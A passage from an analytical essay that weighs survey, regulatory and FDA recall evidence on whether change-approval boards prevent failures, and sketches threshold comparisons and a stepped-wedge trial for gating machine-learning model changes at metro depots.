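DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. That is a sensible way to reach a profession with no membership list, but DORA's quoted 3% margin of error applies to random samples. About 38% of respondents worked in technology and 3% (roughly 30 people) worked in energy. Transport isn't listed as a separate industry.

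Survey answers also reflect how people judge their own work. Toby Weston, who helped run DORA's survey at Deutsche Bank, warns in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* that experienced teams may rate themselves more harshly than less capable ones. If the experienced teams are also the ones that have moved away from approval boards, the survey would understate their performance.

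The surveys provide good evidence that outside approval slows software teams down, but much weaker evidence that it prevents no failures.

### Later surveys

Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* calls an approval process "orthodox" if it has a committee, several levels of management, fixed windows for changes, and a rule that whoever requests a change may not carry it out. Companies with a lot of orthodox approval were nine times more likely to be inefficient than companies with little. But Puppet's criteria for an efficient process included needing only one approval and taking less than two weeks, so the result is close to true by definition.

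In Puppet's survey, one group of companies combined the heaviest orthodox approval with the most automation. These companies released less often and had a lower success rate for changes, yet their staff were the most confident that the process was working. Staff also said that rubber-stamping was common and that teams regularly bypassed the process without consequences. A survey that finds no benefit from approval in companies like these may be measuring approval that nobody carries out properly. Team Topologies quotes a Morgan Stanley executive who described an engineer counting 81 steps to create and approve the paperwork for a single line of code. Most of those steps probably did not involve examining the code.

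The same group's one good result was in repairing security weaknesses. Among its companies with the most developed DevOps practices, 75% could fully repair a critical weakness within a day, compared with 60% of similarly advanced companies that relied on automation and little orthodox approval. The heavy-approval companies did worse at restoring service after an incident, at 68% compared with 77%. Heavy approval evidently doesn't stop a company from acting quickly when it thinks the matter is urgent.

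Forrester, a research and consulting firm, distinguishes the approval board from the wider process of managing changes. Its *The New Change Management* found no correlation between sending every change to a board and either the failure rate or service availability, but a strong correlation between effective change management and better availability. The second result may be partly circular, since people whose services rarely fail will tend to think their change process is effective. Forrester also disputes the claim that *Accelerate* disproves change management, because the research in *Accelerate* was about who approves changes, not whether a company should have a process at all.

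The book gives operators little help in deciding whether to send only the riskier changes to a board. Requiring approval for high-risk changes alone was not correlated with delivery performance, according to a reader's notes, *book thoughts and notes accelerate*. It apparently wasn't associated with the lower performance found with outside approval in general. But delivery performance mostly measures speed and recovery, so this finding doesn't show whether such approval prevented serious failures.

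### The FCA's review of financial firms

For a review published in 2021, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority collected data, rather than estimates, on a year's technology changes and incidents from 23 firms: eight in wholesale finance, eight in retail finance and seven in insurance. Four more firms provided their complete logs. The FCA also used questionnaires and workshops to find out how the firms managed changes.

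| Changes in 2019 | Number | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | "Over 1m" | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

The FCA's totals don't quite fit together. It counts 13,767 incidents, which at a rate of 1.6% implies about 860,000 changes, but the reported total is more than a million. Its annex mentions nearly 20,000 incidents, which would be about 2% of a million changes. The four extra firms may explain part of the difference. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main comparison. If the firms made 860,000 changes, about 1.4% of the non-major ones caused an incident, so major changes were about 2.7 times as likely to cause one.

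The firms relied on change advisory boards as one of their key controls on major changes. The boards approved over 90% of the changes they considered, and some rejected none all year. The FCA says this raises questions about how effective the boards were, and suggests that many of them did more to schedule changes than to judge whether they should go ahead.

That suspicion is fair, but the higher failure rate of major changes doesn't show whether the boards reduced incidents.

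### Why a useful board can have the worse failure rate

Firms send changes to a board because they expect them to be risky, so a higher failure rate among those changes does not show that the board is at fault. Workshop participants told the FCA that major changes fail more often because they are complex and hard to break into smaller pieces.

Suppose a firm makes 9,000 routine changes and 1,000 major ones in a year. The routine changes get no board review, and 135 of them, or 1.5%, cause an incident. The board reviews all the major changes, and 40 of them, or 4%, cause an incident. Those figures are consistent with three very different boards:

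| Major changes | Useful board | Useless board | Harmful board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents if there had been no board | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Effect of the board | Prevents 40 | None | Adds 10 |
| Incidents that occurred | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Failure rate | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The useful board asks questions that lead teams to repair half of the changes that would have failed. The harmful board delays changes until teams combine them into larger and riskier ones, which is DORA's concern. The firm's records would show 4% against 1.5% in all three cases. The approval rate wouldn't distinguish the cases either, because the useful board could have approved all 1,000 changes after the repairs.

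Only the first two rows of the table differ. No record contains the figures in those rows, because nobody can observe how many reviewed changes would have failed without review. To estimate that number, the firm needs data on similar changes that didn't go to a board.

Emergency changes are an imperfect example of such a group. Firms cut short some of the usual checks for these, yet only 1.5% were recorded as causing incidents, slightly less than the rate for changes in general. But many emergency changes repair a service that is already failing. As the FCA points out, staff may already have an incident open, so they may not record a new one if the repair makes things worse. The true rate could therefore be higher than 1.5%.

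### Findings that favour governance, and failures no board would see

Some of the FCA's results support oversight. A smaller share of changes caused incidents at firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year than at firms with newer ones. The same was true of firms that managed risk continuously during a project instead of checking it occasionally.

The obvious explanation is that people get better at a procedure with practice, but firms also often replace their procedures after a string of failures, so new procedures can be associated with failures they didn't cause. The sample is also small. With 23 firms, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.41 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. And "governance" covers much more than a board's power to refuse a change.

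Firms that described more of their development as DevOps had a slightly higher change failure rate, even though they tended to have fewer outdated systems, which the FCA found was associated with fewer failures. The FCA rightly draws no firm conclusion from so few firms, and the same caution should apply to its finding about long-standing governance.

The FCA and DORA agree that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. The FCA's evidence, which includes incident data as well as questionnaires, makes DORA's warning about large batches more convincing. An operator can keep approval and still heed this warning by reviewing small changes quickly and not letting teams save them up.

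A board also can't stop a failure that doesn't begin with a change. Change was the root cause of 24% of the incidents that firms classed as high severity, so even a perfect gate on every change would have left about three-quarters of them. The preventable share could be even smaller for machine-learning models, because drift can make a model worse when nobody has changed anything.

Changes made by suppliers are particularly easy to miss. Outside companies did over 30% of the firms' development work, but most firms did not track supplier changes effectively, and they complained that suppliers often didn't announce them. Across all FCA-regulated firms, suppliers accounted for 18% of the incidents reported in 2019, and 22% of those came from supplier changes, or roughly 40 of the nearly 1,000 incidents reported that year. An approval board could have prevented few of these if it never heard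 about the changes.

A failed change to a bank's software often stops a service, so somebody records an incident. A metro's door-fault model can get worse without anyone noticing, so the metro could have a change failure rate of zero while the model missed more and more faults. Any study of approval gates for machine-learning models would have to measure the models' performance after each change rather than rely on reported incidents.

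### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are a closer comparison in one respect, because many contain machine-learning models and an outside body reviews them before sale. The US FDA has two main review routes. Premarket approval, the stricter one, requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials. Under the lighter route, 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

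In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA judged could involve serious injury or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had gone through the FDA's lighter review route and 21 (19%) through the stricter one. These shares don't show which route has the lower recall rate, because far more devices take the lighter route. Suppose 20 of 1,000 devices from the lighter route are recalled, and two of 50 from the stricter route. The lighter route then accounts for 91% of recalls, even though its recall rate is 2% and the stricter route's is 4%.

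Correcting for the number of devices would still not show whether strict review prevents recalls, because the FDA reserves its strictest review for the most dangerous devices, such as heart valves. These devices could have a higher recall rate even if the review prevented many recalls. The same difficulty arises with the major changes at financial firms.

Branden Lee and colleagues studied 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, about 6%, in 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, a test of how well a device works on patients.

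The early recalls suggest that the FDA's review missed problems that soon appeared in use. But early recalls look more common than they will eventually be, because a device authorised in 2024 has had no time for a late one. A recall also depends on someone noticing the fault and the manufacturer acting on it, so a faulty device that nobody monitors may never be recalled.

The larger limitation is that all 950 devices had passed FDA review. Without a comparable group that never faced review, nobody can tell from these figures how many faulty devices the FDA kept off the market, or how many manufacturers improved a device because they knew it would be reviewed. The narrower lesson for a metro is that reviewers should be wary of approving a model that nobody has tested in the conditions where staff will use it. The invented metro has an easier task than the FDA, which decides whether a product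 may be sold across a whole country, because the metro is approving a model only for its own trains and can test it on them first.

### Comparing changes near a threshold

An organisation with good records could get some evidence on whether approval reduces incidents without running a new experiment. Suppose a utility scores the risk of each software change from 0 to 100 and sends those with 60 or more to a board. Changes that score 58 or 59 are almost as risky as those that score 60 or 61, but they don't go to the board. If the changes just below 60 cause clearly more incidents than those just above, the board is probably preventing some.

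Comparing only changes that score near the threshold avoids comparing very risky changes with routine ones. The method fails if teams adjust their scores to avoid the board, though this would show up as a suspicious number of changes scoring exactly 59. The result also applies only to changes near the threshold, so the utility would still not know how the board affects a change that scores 95.

### A trial across depots

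A better study would introduce gates gradually, in random order. Suppose 12 metros and railways, each with ten maintenance depots, agree to take part. At first, all 120 depots approve model changes as many software teams do, with automatic tests and a check by a colleague. Every six months, 30 more depots, chosen by lottery, switch to a full approval gate, where independent reviewers can refuse a change.

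| Depots | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 | Months 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 | Colleague | Gate | Gate | Gate | Gate |
| Next 30 | Colleague | Colleague | Gate | Gate | Gate |
| Next 30 | Colleague | Colleague | Colleague | Gate | Gate |
| Last 30 | Colleague | Colleague | Colleague | Colleague | Gate |

Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial. A hard winter in months 13 to 18 would affect depots with and without a gate, so the researchers can separate the effect of the weather from that of the gate. Without the lottery, the best-run depots would probably volunteer to go first, and their good management would make the gate look more effective than it is. Every depot eventually gets the gate, which may make it easier to persuade operators to join.

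The trial has to be this large because failures caused by changes are fairly rare. Suppose 4% of model changes cause a failure without a gate, close to the FCA's figure for major changes, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a gate that halves this to 2%. The usual formula for the number of changes in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.02, n is about 1,140 changes per group, or 2,280 in total. A metro with ten depots, each making one change a month, would need 19 years to reach that total.

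Even 2,280 changes would be too few, because changes at the same depot share staff and equipment and tend to succeed or fail together. A common correction is to multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of changes per depot and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 30 changes per depot and a ρ of only 0.02, the trial needs about 3,600 changes, which 120 depots would make in 30 months. The researchers would probably need somewhat more, because separating the gate's effect from the effect of time also requires data.

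### What the trial should count

The researchers should count every change from the day a team proposes it, including changes that reviewers later refuse or delay. They should also count all door faults and cancelled trains per train-day, whatever the cause. Without this wider count, they would miss the harm from a gate that halved the failures from bad changes but delayed useful models for months, which could leave passengers worse off.

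Someone also has to retest each model three months after a change to find silent failures that never become incidents. The people who judge whether a change has failed should not know which depots had a gate, because a researcher who believes in gates might unintentionally classify a doubtful case in the gates' favour.

Assigning gates to depots by lottery works only if each depot can make its own changes to its model, such as setting a different alarm level or adding a type of train. If all ten depots in a metro share one model, the metro can't release a new version with a gate at one depot and without a gate at another. The lottery would then have to choose among whole metros, and twelve metros would be too few for a convincing result. Staff also talk to each other, so a project team that learns from one depot's reviewers to look for data leakage will check for it everywhere. The depots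 without a gate will improve too, and the trial would underestimate the gates' effect.

It would help to record how the reviews went, including what share of planted defects the reviewers found. A finding that gates made no difference to failures would support a lighter process much more strongly if reviewers had found nine in ten planted defects than if they had found two in ten, because the lower rate would mean the study had only shown that poor reviews achieve little.

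Such a trial should exclude uses where a model's failure could kill someone. No metro should cancel door inspections on a colleague's approval alone to measure the effect on passenger injuries, and in many places the law wouldn't allow it. Such accidents are also too rare for a trial of 120 depots to detect a difference in 30 months. Operators could use the trial's results to decide how much review to give a model that adds inspections or forecasts crowding. For the excluded uses, they would still have to rely on weaker evidence about whether reviewers can find serious defects in a test and whether past accidents had causes that a competent reviewer could have seen beforehand.
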